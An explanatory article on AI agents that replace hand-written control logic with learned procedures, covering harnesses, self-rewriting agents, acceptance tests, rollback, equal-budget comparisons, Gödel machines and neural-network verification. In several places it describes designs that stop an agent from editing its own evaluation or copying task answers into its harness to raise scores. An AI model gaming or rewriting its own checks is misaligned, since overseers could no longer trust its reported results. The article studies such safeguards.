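# Replacing hand-written control logic with learned procedures in AI agents: verification, fallback and drift

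## What is being replaced, and by what?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out and using the result to choose the next one. Its control logic is the code that determines when to plan, act, check, retry or stop, as distinct from the models and tools which that code calls. Programmers usually write control logic by hand. Some systems now replace pieces of it with procedures learned from data or experience, and a few agents rewrite their own code in this way. Since before language models existed, control engineers, statisticians and medical-device regulators have had to decide how to check a new procedure before it takes over, and what to do if it fails anyway.

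In agents built around a large language model, most control logic sits in the harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools, memory and workflow that turn the model into an agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the software that then runs it, but the paper uses one word for both because they overlap so much in practice. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jobs that a harness does, including running the main loop, handling tools, and managing memory, scheduling and permissions.

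How well the harness does its job matters a good deal. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, cite evaluations in which the same model failed in different ways inside different harnesses, sometimes quitting before it had tested its work and sometimes looping on a failed command. The amount of text the model processed per solved task could differ by a factor of ten. Updating the harness can therefore change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out about coding agents.

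### A warehouse cart

A cart that carries pallets around a warehouse might follow three hand-written rules. To choose a route, the software divides the floor map into small squares, gives a higher penalty to squares near shelves, and picks the path with the lowest total penalty. The cart brakes whenever a sensor detects something less than 2 metres ahead. If the load sensor still reads empty after a lift, the cart backs off, measures the pallet's position again and retries. After three failures, it stops and calls a person.

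The cart is invented, but real systems use similar rules. The default route planner in Nav2, an open-source navigation system for robots, also searches a map for the path with the lowest total penalty and keeps its distance from obstacles (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023, *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*). *ADAPT* (2025) presents an autonomous forklift for construction sites. If it fails to pick up a pallet, the forklift performs a recovery action and tries again. Braking falls under industrial safety rules, and ISO 3691-4 (2023) sets safety requirements for driverless trucks, including automated guided carts, and specifies how to verify that they are met.

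Knowing that a machine has a retry rule tells us little about how it behaves. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes a control mechanism by seven properties: the state it reads, where control lies, what triggers it, what it keeps afterwards, how it handles failure, what it learns and what limits its use of resources. The cart's retry rule reads the load sensor and a counter. An empty reading after a lift triggers the rule, the counter lasts until the end of the job, and the cart calls for help after the third failure. The rule learns nothing, so failures on earlier jobs don't change how the cart handles later ones.

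### Weights, code and instructions

A learned procedure can consist of network weights, generated code or stored instructions, and its form largely determines how people can inspect and test it.

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the data. A network could replace the cart's route rule by taking the positions of all the other carts as input and producing the cart's next move. Amazon Robotics trained the models in *DeepFleet* (2025) on movement records from hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. *DeepFleet* names adaptive routing as one intended use but tests the models only on forecasting traffic. The smallest of the four models has 13 million weights and contains no written rule. The company tested the models by comparing 60-second forecasts with seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out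 of training. The best model overall misjudged the share of time that robots lose to congestion by 3.4%.

*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes neural control policies as hard to check by any method stronger than testing. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), however, applies model checking to networks whose weights a language model wrote. Model checking automatically searches the states that a mathematical model of the system can reach. It checks the function that a network computes, so nobody has to understand the weights.

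Generated code is an ordinary program written by a language model or a search procedure. For the cart, it might be a forty-line function that chooses between retrying, changing the angle of approach and giving up, depending on the loading bay. A programmer can read it, compare it with the old version and run it on chosen inputs. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) stress that code is executable and inspectable, and that it keeps the state of a task from one step to the next. *Code Evolution for Control* reports that programs found by search performed competitively with neural networks and were much easier to interpret. Generated code gets harder to interpret as it grows, however. Shah and Kathrotia say production harnesses run to tens of thousands of lines, and describe two edits that each look sensible alone but clash, because a new output filter cuts off the error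 trace that a new check needs.

Stored instructions are text that a language model reads before it acts. If a language model planned the cart's jobs, the text might read: "At bay 14, approach from the left; the pallets there sit crooked." Anyone in the warehouse can check whether that is true, but its effect is harder to predict because it depends on the model that reads it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) rates natural-language instructions as impossible to verify before execution. *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that different agents, or different runs of one agent, may interpret the same written safety rule differently. To address this, *SIGIL* (2026) translates the text into a program, so that the order of steps no longer depends on the model's compliance, but the translation still requires knowing what the text meant. When *SkillSpec* (2026) checked real packages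 of instructions and scripts, reasoning about the code was consistently reliable, and the main bottleneck was vaguely stated intent.

A procedure that is easy to read may be hard to check. Readers can understand a sentence, but by itself it determines rather little of what an agent does, while a network's weights are unreadable but define a single function that a tool can examine. Text and code have a practical advantage over weights when a procedure changes. Wei and colleagues observe that people can compare two versions directly, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference between two sets of weights may take further experiments.

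### The replacement cycle

Whatever its form, a learned procedure enters service by roughly the same route. The version now in service is the incumbent, and the version proposed to replace it is the candidate. On the cart, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The cart records its experience: routes, stops and failed pick-ups, with the sensor readings for each.
2. An engineer, a training run or a language model finds that most failures happen at bay 14 and proposes a candidate, a new retry procedure.
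3. The candidate runs on recorded and simulated jobs under an acceptance rule, a test that people have stated beforehand. The rule might demand fewer failed pick-ups and no more collisions.
4. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent. If it fails, the old incumbent stays.
5. Staff monitor the new incumbent and compare its failures in service with its failures in the tests.
6. If monitoring turns up trouble, control falls back to a trusted procedure or the operators roll the software back.

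Shah and Kathrotia divide the cycle into diagnosing, proposing, validating and deploying, and Fu and colleagues describe a similar five-stage loop. Both end at adoption, but a machine that runs for years also needs the steps that come after.

Fallback hands control to a trusted procedure while the system is running, perhaps a fraction of a second after someone steps into the aisle. It needs that procedure loaded and ready, and a monitor that can switch to it quickly enough. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one in time to keep the system safe. Rollback reinstalls an earlier version after a replacement has gone into service, possibly weeks after, and needs a saved copy of that version. It changes what the cart does from then on but can't undo damage the cart has already done.

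Verification, the third step, can mean proof or testing. The braking rule shows the difference. A cart moving at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes bite and a deceleration $a$, stops within

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs about 1.58 metres to stop, so braking 2 metres from an obstacle is enough. This calculation proves the same for every slower speed, shorter delay and harder braking, including combinations that nobody has tried. But the proof depends on its assumptions. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance grows to 2.7 metres and the cart hits a stationary obstacle that it detected on time. A thousand trial stops would prove nothing about untried cases, but some might have taken place on a wet floor and exposed the problem.

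What the candidate replaces also matters. A new route procedure changes one module, and a bad one produces bad routes. The cart's owners could instead replace the learning process, meaning the software that picks which failures to study, writes candidates or runs the tests. A fault there does not show up on the warehouse floor at first, but it affects every later candidate, and a fault in the tests also makes faults harder to notice. Wei and colleagues therefore let an agent revise its own provisional checks but do not let it edit the final assessment, including the records that determine the result.

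Even if the learning process is sound, a series of replacements can gradually move an agent away from its original performance or safety behaviour. This is called drift, and it can happen even when no single replacement goes wrong. Suppose the acceptance rule lets a candidate complete half a percentage point fewer of the old jobs if it does better on new ones. After ten replacements, the cart may complete five percentage points fewer of the old jobs, even though every replacement passed its tests.

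### Reasons to replace, and the price

Hand-written rules cover only the cases their programmers foresaw. The cart's retry rule doesn't cover a bay where pallets always sit crooked, and a programmer who adds that case will still miss others. Some cases are also too complex for simple rules. *DeepFleet* notes that established methods for routing many robots work well for abstract robots but scale poorly once the robots have realistic dynamics and physical limits.

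Cost and speed are the other motives, especially where fixed code calls an expensive language model at every step. Su (2026), in *Human-Inspired Continuous Learning of Internal Reasoning Processes*, treats hand-designed modules as a safe starting point for an agent, to be replaced once a learned procedure passes verification. The agent's simulated task was to find when a temperature sensor failed. Without learning, it called the language model about four times per run and took 32.42 seconds on average. A version that reused its logs but kept its fixed logic needed three calls and 26.16 seconds. A version that let the model write a local decision program needed only one call but took 28.37 seconds, because writing and checking the program also took time. Su ran each version 20 times, and the difference between the two learning versions was not statistically significant. The comparison does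 not report how often each version found the right moment.

An agent may need to reuse a generated procedure before the savings outweigh the work of building it. Wei and colleagues recount a demonstration in which an agent built its own spreadsheet tools. On the first task, tool calls fell from 13 to 3 but the time taken rose by 54.9%, and savings appeared from the second task on. They also found that two sets of figures from this demonstration disagree, so it is only an illustration of the pattern.

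In exchange, the owners give up rules that a person can read. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) prints a dozen lines of control logic for a mobile robot. According to a comment in the code, the robot recharges when its battery is low, but the condition beneath it is "if not" battery low. This is probably a printing error, and a careful reader would catch it in a minute. If the same mistake were spread across several million weights, nobody could catch it until it affected the robot's behaviour.

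Teams that replace hand-written logic also give up its known failure record. Macenski and colleagues write that dozens, if not hundreds, of companies and researchers have used Nav2's default planner over ten years. Its paths are about 5% longer than the alternatives' because its developers tuned it to keep a margin from obstacles and run down the middle of hallways. A replacement judged only on path length could easily beat it by cutting that margin, and whoever wrote the acceptance rule might not know that the margin was deliberate. Still, maintaining code by hand doesn't guarantee steady quality. Shah and Kathrotia point to audits of dozens of human-maintained harness releases, in which manual tuning often stalled or broke tasks that had worked before.

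### Three meanings of stability

Writers on all of this ask that a replacement be "stable", and they do not always mean the same thing.

In control engineering, a system is stable if its physical response to a disturbance stays bounded. If someone bumps the cart 5 centimetres off its line, a stable steering controller keeps the deviation small and, under stronger definitions, brings it back to zero. An unstable one overcorrects in wider and wider swings. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) uses the word in a physical sense, listing stability with speed, load and steering among the things a guided vehicle's control system must safely control.

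In machine learning, stability often means that performance does not fall. For example, the cart completes as many jobs this month as last month, although the goods or the floor plan have changed. Software engineers tend to mean that the program keeps running without crashing or hanging, or that it recovers if it does. Su moves between these senses, first asking for "superior performance and stability" before a learned procedure replaces fixed code, and later describing recovery functions that return the system to "stable states" after a power loss or sensor fault.

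A cart can have any of these properties without the others. Its software may run for a year without crashing while the steering swings from side to side. It may steer faultlessly while deliveries fall by a tenth, or its program may crash and leave it safely braked. An acceptance rule that requires stability therefore has to specify which quantity is measured. Wei and colleagues use the word in a further sense, taken from statistical learning theory, in which an update process is stable if replacing one of the tasks it learned from would barely change the resulting agent's performance.

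## How do agents replace their own fixed code?

Su's framework, published in February 2026, would let an agent replace nearly all of its control logic with learned procedures. The agent starts with hand-written modules for thinking, reflecting, acting, learning, verifying and scheduling. It records every prompt, reply, action and observation in order, and learns from this record while it works. When a learned procedure outperforms a module and passes verification, it may replace that module. Because verification is itself a module, a learned procedure could eventually replace the code that checks learned procedures.

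Three safeguards limit the risk of replacing a hand-written module with a learned procedure. The agent tests the procedure in simulation or under controlled conditions before relying on it. It keeps basic reboot and recovery functions, which return it to a stable state after a critical failure such as a power loss or a broken sensor. A language model judges whether the procedure is reliable enough to replace the original module.

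Su's framework sets no pass mark for the tests. Its examples of critical failures are breakdowns, but a bad procedure may not break anything. A warehouse cart that gives up on pallets it could have lifted still has power and working sensors, so nothing would trigger a recovery. The language model's judgement is weak protection if the same model wrote the procedure, because it may overlook the same problem when writing the procedure and when judging it.

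Under a further rule, an agent that adopts a new way of learning keeps the old one for a time and goes back to it if performance falls or the system becomes unstable. The framework doesn't specify how long the agent should keep the old method. The period would probably have to be long, because a faulty learning method causes damage through the candidates it produces, and several of those may be in use before anyone notices a pattern.

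### Su's sensor experiment

Su tried the framework on the temperature-sensor task described earlier, with a DeepSeek chat model doing the reasoning. The simulated sensor gives eight readings. A healthy sensor reads between 0 and 20°C and a faulty one between −5 and 25°C, so a faulty reading can look normal. The agent can also ask for the sensor's health status.

The baseline discarded its records after every run and had an average runtime of 32.42 seconds. The second method gave the model the logs of earlier runs, so the model learned to request several kinds of data at once, and the average was 26.16 seconds. The third method also encouraged the model to write a local program to replace the fixed decision logic, and averaged 28.37 seconds.

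Replacing code reduced runtime by 12.5%. The 23.9% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is for reusing logs, and it is too high. Log reuse cut runtime from 32.42 seconds to 26.16, a reduction of 19.3%. The 23.9% figure comes from dividing the 6.26 seconds saved by the shorter time instead of the original. Both methods were significantly faster than the baseline.

We can learn little from these results about replacement as the framework describes it. The third method averaged one model call per run, which suggests that the model wrote a new program each time. A stored program would have needed no calls after the first run. The experiment also did not include a hand-written fault finder for comparison. If the health status is available for every reading, a short loop could find the fault without calling a model. Each run ended as soon as the model gave a definite answer, right or wrong,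 and Su reports no accuracy figures and no test of safety or rollback.

### Precedents in Soar and ACT-R

Turning slow reasoning into a quick rule is an old idea in cognitive architectures, which are programs that model the human mind as a whole. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) surveyed 84 of them in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*. Two of the best known, Soar and ACT-R, apply if-then rules to symbols that represent facts about the world.

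When Soar cannot decide what to do next, it sets up a smaller problem to settle that choice, solves it, and returns the result to the main task. A process called chunking then compiles the solution into a new rule, as Fan and Lan describe, so Soar doesn't have to repeat the search next time. The rule takes effect immediately, and if the reasoning behind it was wrong, Soar will repeat the mistake more quickly because it no longer does the search.

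ACT-R is more cautious. It chooses among applicable rules by their utility, an estimate of how useful each has been. Production compilation merges two rules that fire in sequence into one. The new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time ACT-R derives the same rule again. The older rules stay in control until the new rule's utility is high enough for ACT-R to choose it over them. They remain in memory afterwards, whereas Su's framework lets the agent remove the module it has replaced.

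A recent experiment uses a similar waiting period. Hu and Huang (2026), in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*, built a simulated agent that produces financial reports in three steps: selecting records, resolving duplicates and converting amounts. If a step fails, the agent tries a different action for that step on a small part of the data and then submits the whole report for checking. It may use the new action from the start of later tasks only after two different tasks have fully passed with it and its score has reached 0.7. The score is

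$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

where $s$ is the number of recorded successes and $f$ the number of failures. Two successes without a failure give 0.75, so the score requirement adds nothing when tests are perfect, as Hu and Huang prove. It begins to matter when tests fail. After one failure, an action needs four successes to qualify.

The agent records this evidence separately for each software version, so success with an old version doesn't qualify an action for a new one. On a version the agent had never seen, small trials raised its success rate from 24.0% to 70.0%, but trying the available actions in turn reached 79.0%. On familiar versions, a control without the score requirement did as well as the full method. The experiment supports trying a replacement on a small scale first, but does not show that the waiting rule helps.

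### What recent agents can change

Other agents keep their changes from one run to the next, and they vary widely in how much of themselves they can rewrite. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), rewrites its own source code. So does the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. It is named after Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that could rewrite itself after proving that the change was an improvement, but it relies on test scores instead of proofs. Both agents keep earlier versions as starting points for later changes. Wei and colleagues point out that putting an archived version into service takes a separate decision.

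*MOSS* (2026) also describes an agent whose source code changes, but a separate coding agent does the editing. Temporary copies of the agent replay a batch of tasks with the new code. The user can read the plans, code changes and scores, and must approve the new version before it replaces the old one. If the new version then fails a health check, the system automatically restores the old one. On an agent system called OpenClaw, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in one cycle. Four tasks are too few to tell how the rewritten agent would do on others.

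Other designs do not change the main control loop. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model with fixed weights looks for recurring failures in its execution records and proposes small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system keeps an edit if it improves performance without unacceptable regressions on held-out tasks, which are separate from the tasks that prompted the edit. Wei and colleagues note that the system reuses the same held-out tasks, so they stop being an independent check.

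*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) improves agents without needing access to their source code, including Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent. It adds instruction files and enforces checks around the agent's actions, but leaves the underlying program unchanged. In a repair task, for example, an "edit gate" stops Claude Code from changing an existing file until it has written down what the change must preserve and prepared a script to test it.

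People have a stronger reason to control which changes persist when agents operate robots. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works with RATs, a team of language-model agents that writes programs for a robot arm. A coding agent studies failed trials and proposes changes to the arm's skills, basic operations and rules. Each change has a switch that is off by default. The change must pass unit tests and a review in which other agents look for faults, and with the switch off, the new code must match the old version byte for byte. There is no automatic acceptance test, so the researchers decide which switches to turn on. In one round, they turned on 41 of 55.

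*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also lets the learning process change. One layer carries out tasks, a second rewrites the first, and a third rewrites the second's strategy. The code that runs the third layer, the evaluation signals, and the split between training and test tasks are all fixed. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by changing how it is calculated.

| System | What can change | Who proposes changes | What decides | What remains |
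|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA and Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's source code | The agent | Test scores | Earlier versions |
| *MOSS* | Source code, including the harness | A separate coding agent | Replayed tasks, then the user | User data and a version to restore |
| *Self-Harness* | Selected parts of the harness | The same fixed model that does the tasks | Regression tests and an acceptance rule | The overall control architecture |
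| Vestrum, by Parashar and colleagues | Checks, retrieval, memory and division of work | Separate language-model calls | A content filter, development tests and sometimes validation | The base agent and notes on earlier attempts |
| RegHarness, by Liu and colleagues | Robot skills, basic operations and rules | A coding agent | Tests, then the researchers | The old behaviour when switches are off |
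| Hierarchical Self-Improvement, by Zhou | The harness and the strategy for rewriting it | The same fixed model that does the tasks | Rewards and the model's own selection | Saved versions and a fixed outer layer |

When a stronger model proposes the changes, a gain may partly come from what that model already knew rather than from the agent's experience. In RegHarness, Claude Opus 5.5 revised the skills, while a low-cost DeepSeek model carried out the trials. Vestrum used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a harness in which Claude Sonnet 5 did the work. *Self-Harness* and Zhou avoid this problem by using one model throughout.

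### Which parts of Vestrum's search mattered

Vestrum learns from very few tasks, with only seven for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that grades software work with hidden tests. With so few, the easiest way to raise the score is to copy the tasks' answers, names or file paths into the harness. Parashar and colleagues therefore use a language model and a text search to reject any change that contains facts from particular development tasks. On another benchmark, in which agents label cell types in tissue, the language model rejected 5 of 19 proposed changes for this reason.

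Changes that pass the filter are then tested together. On Terminal-Bench, they had to pass checks that Claude Code had failed in every run, fail no additional checks on other kinds of task, and keep the cost below 1.5 times Claude Code's. The accepted harness also went through four validation tasks. On eight new tasks, with two runs each, it passed an average of 105.5 out of 150 checks, against 95.5 for Claude Code alone. Results improved on four tasks and stayed the same on the other four. The harness cost 3% more to run.

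Parashar and colleagues also removed parts of the search to see what each contributed. One part, the "ceiling probe", gave Claude Code a written solution procedure for each development task. Claude Code passed no new checks on two of the seven tasks even with this help, so Vestrum stopped looking for procedures for those two. In the table, a gain is a check that Claude Code failed every time and the new harness passed every time. Starting with the ceiling probe, each part removed is also left out in the rows below it.

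| Version of the search | Checks gained | Checks lost | Cost relative to Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full search | 16 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Without notes from earlier rounds | 10 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Without the ceiling probe | 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Also without failure classes, the content filter or limits by task type | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Also without locating the step where an error began | 9 percentage points, from single runs | not counted | 2.3 |
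| Also without execution records, using only final outputs | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |

The table suggests that choosing which failures to work on mattered more than generating ideas for fixing them. But the evidence is thin, because there was only one search per version and all these figures come from development tasks. The researchers removed the content filter together with two other parts, so we can't tell how much it contributed alone. In that version, the first change tried also lost two checks on another type of task, and three gains on one task disappeared when the task ran again.

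The search also produced some evidence about language models as judges. After the full set of changes had run, a model read the execution records and identified parts that seemed inactive or harmful. Vestrum disabled or dropped those parts and tested the shorter version. It gained 11 checks and lost 4, whereas the longer version had gained 16 and lost 1, so the longer version went forward. Acting on the model's plausible explanation would have made the harness worse, but Vestrum admitted changes based on measured results.

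Checking every finished answer also made results worse overall. On AMA-Bench, which tests memory of long records, a model that reviewed 120 answers fixed 5 and broke 9. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, a similar reviewer improved 2 answers and worsened 6. Vestrum kept checks that compared an intermediate result with recorded evidence before the agent used the result. On AMA-Bench, one such check repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. Su's third safeguard depends on the less reliable kind of check unless the model has independent evidence about the procedure it is judging.

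### Better skills and closer supervision

RegHarness measures separately how much learned skills and closer control during a task help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original RATs system succeeded in 71 of 180 simulated trials. It succeeded in 135 with the refined skills and the old control loop, and in 105 with the old skills and a new control loop. With both changes, it succeeded in 158.

The new loop tests one step at a time. Before each test, it resets the scene and replays the steps it has already accepted. It accepts a new step only if the step passes both a verifier and a check by an auditing model. RATs already had an optional mode that tested steps from a reset scene, but that mode succeeded in only 46 trials. It kept a step even after the step failed all four tries, and 46% of the steps it kept were unverified. Resetting and replaying weren't enough without a sound rule for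 what to keep, though the two systems also differed in their instructions and time limits.

The comparison between old and new skills is fairer than the one between control loops, because the control loop and the six-attempt limit stayed the same. The cost of model calls also fell, from $0.57 to $0.21 per successful trial. In the comparison between control loops, the new loop had more chances to check for success. It checked after each step test, an average of 17.7 times per trial, while the old loop checked after each complete attempt, an average of 4.1 times.

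A third of the trials used starting positions that the researchers had also used to develop the skills, so the measured gain from the skills is probably somewhat too high. On 120 trials from other starting positions, the complete new system still succeeded 104 times, compared with 49 for RATs. On a physical robot, the new system succeeded in 28 of 45 attempts and RATs in 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physical robot couldn't undo a failed step by resetting the scene in software.

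### Do the gains survive an equal budget?

An agent that searches for a better harness gets many attempts at its development tasks and learns from the results. If the old harness had the same number of attempts, it might do just as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They compared four ways of spending a budget of five attempts per task:

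- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the same harness and chooses one answer.
- Sequential refinement keeps the harness but uses each attempt to improve the next.
- Harness evolution revises one harness across all the tasks.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, it could use the tasks' unit tests, which show whether an answer is correct. The table gives average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

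| Method | No tests: final answer | With tests: final answer | With tests: best of five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, a difference of about five tasks. This is more evidence against relying on a model's own judgement to decide what to replace. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, because the unchanged original harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one version of the experiment and 56.9% in the other.

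With tests, the final-answer column somewhat favours sampling, which can make five attempts at a task and use the tests to choose a correct one. Harness evolution chooses the best harness and then makes one attempt. The best-of-five column is a closer comparison, and the difference there is 3 points instead of 12.3. Sampling also needs five attempts at every new task, while an agent can reuse an improved harness with little extra computation. That would make harness evolution worthwhile if the improvement carried over to new tasks, but Wang and colleagues found limited generalisation when they kept the search and evaluation tasks separate.

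The study tested only one method of harness evolution, with a component that searches for outside solutions turned off, so it doesn't rule out better methods. Evolution did help in long games that give frequent feedback and require the agent to discover unfamiliar rules. With equal budgets, adapting the harness to each game improved on sequential refinement by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench. However, these gains came from adapting to one game at a time, so they don't show that evolution can find a replacement that works on the next game.

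Most of the other systems have not yet been compared with repeated sampling at an equal budget. Parashar and colleagues list this comparison among their next experiments. Their three rounds of search on Terminal-Bench cost roughly $370, including the final test runs, and nobody knows what Claude Code could have achieved with the same money. They compared Vestrum with GEPA, a prompt-search method, on three memory benchmarks. Vestrum scored 2.3 to 11.9 points higher, and on two of the benchmarks it ran about a quarter as many tasks. But GEPA could change only prompts, and Vestrum used more text during learning on two of the three benchmarks.

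Zhou reports gains of 15 to 39.3 points on four text-based games, and none on NetHack, which was too hard for the underlying model. The model's extended reasoning was off during play, both before and after the harness changed, but on while the model rewrote the harness. The new harness could therefore contain the results of extended reasoning that was unavailable to the original agent. This is useful if the agent can reuse those results many times, but it makes the before-and-after comparison unequal. The gains on the four games also came from evolving the harness on the full set of tasks, with none held out. On two sets of simpler puzzles, the best harnesses scored 0.98 and 1.00 on tasks held out from the search.

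*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether improvements carry over to other games, though it did not equalise budgets. Models built 27 separate harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revised each one twice, using feedback from five games. All versions then played 20 other games. The score gives credit for completed levels, and less credit when the agent takes more actions than people needed. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the five development games but by only 2.80 on the others. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so there may have been no average gain on the other games.

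The average combines large gains and large losses. On the new games, 15 harnesses improved and 12 got worse. When Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the evaluation for selected harnesses, one gained 30.82 points and another lost 16.57, which confirmed that some revisions help and others do harm. The models could keep the previous version whenever a revision looked doubtful, but they never did so in 54 revisions.

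Choosing the version with the highest development score would have raised the average gain on new games from 2.80 to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This rule needs no better model or new revisions, and it keeps the existing version when no revision scores higher. The researchers tried it after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

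## What can be proved about a learned procedure before it takes over?

The strictest rule for accepting a change is to require a proof that it is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that follows this rule, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after that program.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

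$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current code}),$$

where $u$ is the utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Once the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching for better rewrites, so the proof must show that switching now beats waiting for anything the search might find later. Schmidhuber derives from this a theorem that every adopted change is globally optimal for the given utility function, provided the machine's axioms are consistent. The proof also covers the effect of a rewrite on all later rewrites, so as long as the axioms are true, the machine could not adopt a faulty learning method that would spoil future candidates.

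### What a Gödel machine must assume

The axioms have to describe what each hardware instruction does, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, how its environment responds, and the utility function. They also have to include ordinary mathematics and probability theory. The hardware and the code are easy enough to write down, but the environment is much harder. Proving that a new retry procedure for bay 14 will increase a warehouse cart's deliveries would require axioms about how pallets sit, why lifts fail and what jobs will come in next month.

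These axioms can involve probabilities, so randomness alone doesn't rule out a proof. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say that the necessary model, and then the proof, are difficult to obtain for a change to a complex learning system. They accept a statistical certificate instead of a proof, and don't let the system modify the code that issues the certificate.

Consistent axioms can also be false, and a proof may then fail in practice, as the cart's braking proof did on a wet floor.

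Even with true axioms, the search for a proof may take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs exponentially less time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in $10^{20}$ of the running time. The search still has an optimal order of complexity, because that measure ignores constant factors, however large.

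Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to skip any improvement whose benefit is unprovable. Other rewrites are easy to justify. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which will almost certainly save more time than it takes to make. That gain depends mostly on code and hardware, which the axioms describe completely. Most reasons for replacing a cart's control logic depend on the warehouse, which the axioms don't fully describe.

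### Bounding the output of a network

Engineers who verify neural controllers prove that a controller's output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated range. This does not show that the controller is useful. A cart that never moves would satisfy a rule against collisions, so accepting a candidate still requires separate evidence that it does its job.

Many of these networks are built from a simple function, $\mathrm{relu}(z)$, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network might compute

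$$u = \mathrm{relu}(2x-1) - \mathrm{relu}(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

with the requirement that $u$ never exceeds 0.

Bound propagation carries the range of possible inputs through the network one operation at a time. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $2x-1$ runs from −1 to 1, so the first relu's output lies between 0 and 1. The second relu's output also lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between them must lie between $0-1=-1$ and $1-0=1$. The proof fails because the upper bound is above 0.

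The network satisfies the requirement. The first relu reaches 1 only when $x=1$, and the second reaches 0 only when $x=0$, so no input can produce a difference of 1. The interval calculation overestimates the maximum difference because it treats the two terms as independent.

Case splitting removes the pessimism. The first relu changes its behaviour at $x=0.5$, so we can treat each side separately and use the exact formula there:

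- From 0 to 0.5, the first relu is 0 and $u=-x$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.
- From 0.5 to 1, $u=(2x-1)-x=x-1$, which also lies between −0.5 and 0.

Together, the two cases cover every input. We need the exact formulas because, with intervals alone, the piece from some point $a$ up to 1 always has an upper bound of $1-a$, which is positive however many times we split.

The leading tools bound the values inside a network with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers, which often avoids splitting the problem into cases. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$, which equals $x$ when $z=2x-1$. The second relu is exactly $x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, so $u \le x-x=0$, which completes the proof without a split. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer. A tool then uses branch and bound: it splits the cases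 where its bounds are too loose, discards those that pass, and continues until none remain or it finds a counterexample.

Verification time grows because every relu whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. In the example, only the first relu has two cases, since $x$ is never negative. A network with 300 undecided relus could have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Good bounds rule out most of them in practice, but probably no shortcut works for every network. Manino, a researcher at the University of Manchester, has translated logic formulas into relu networks, so that checking the network shows whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on all relu networks would therefore be fast on all such formulas, and no known method is fast on all of them.

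### From ACAS Xu to image classifiers

The field's standard test comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and used them in 2017 to test an early verifier called Reluplex.

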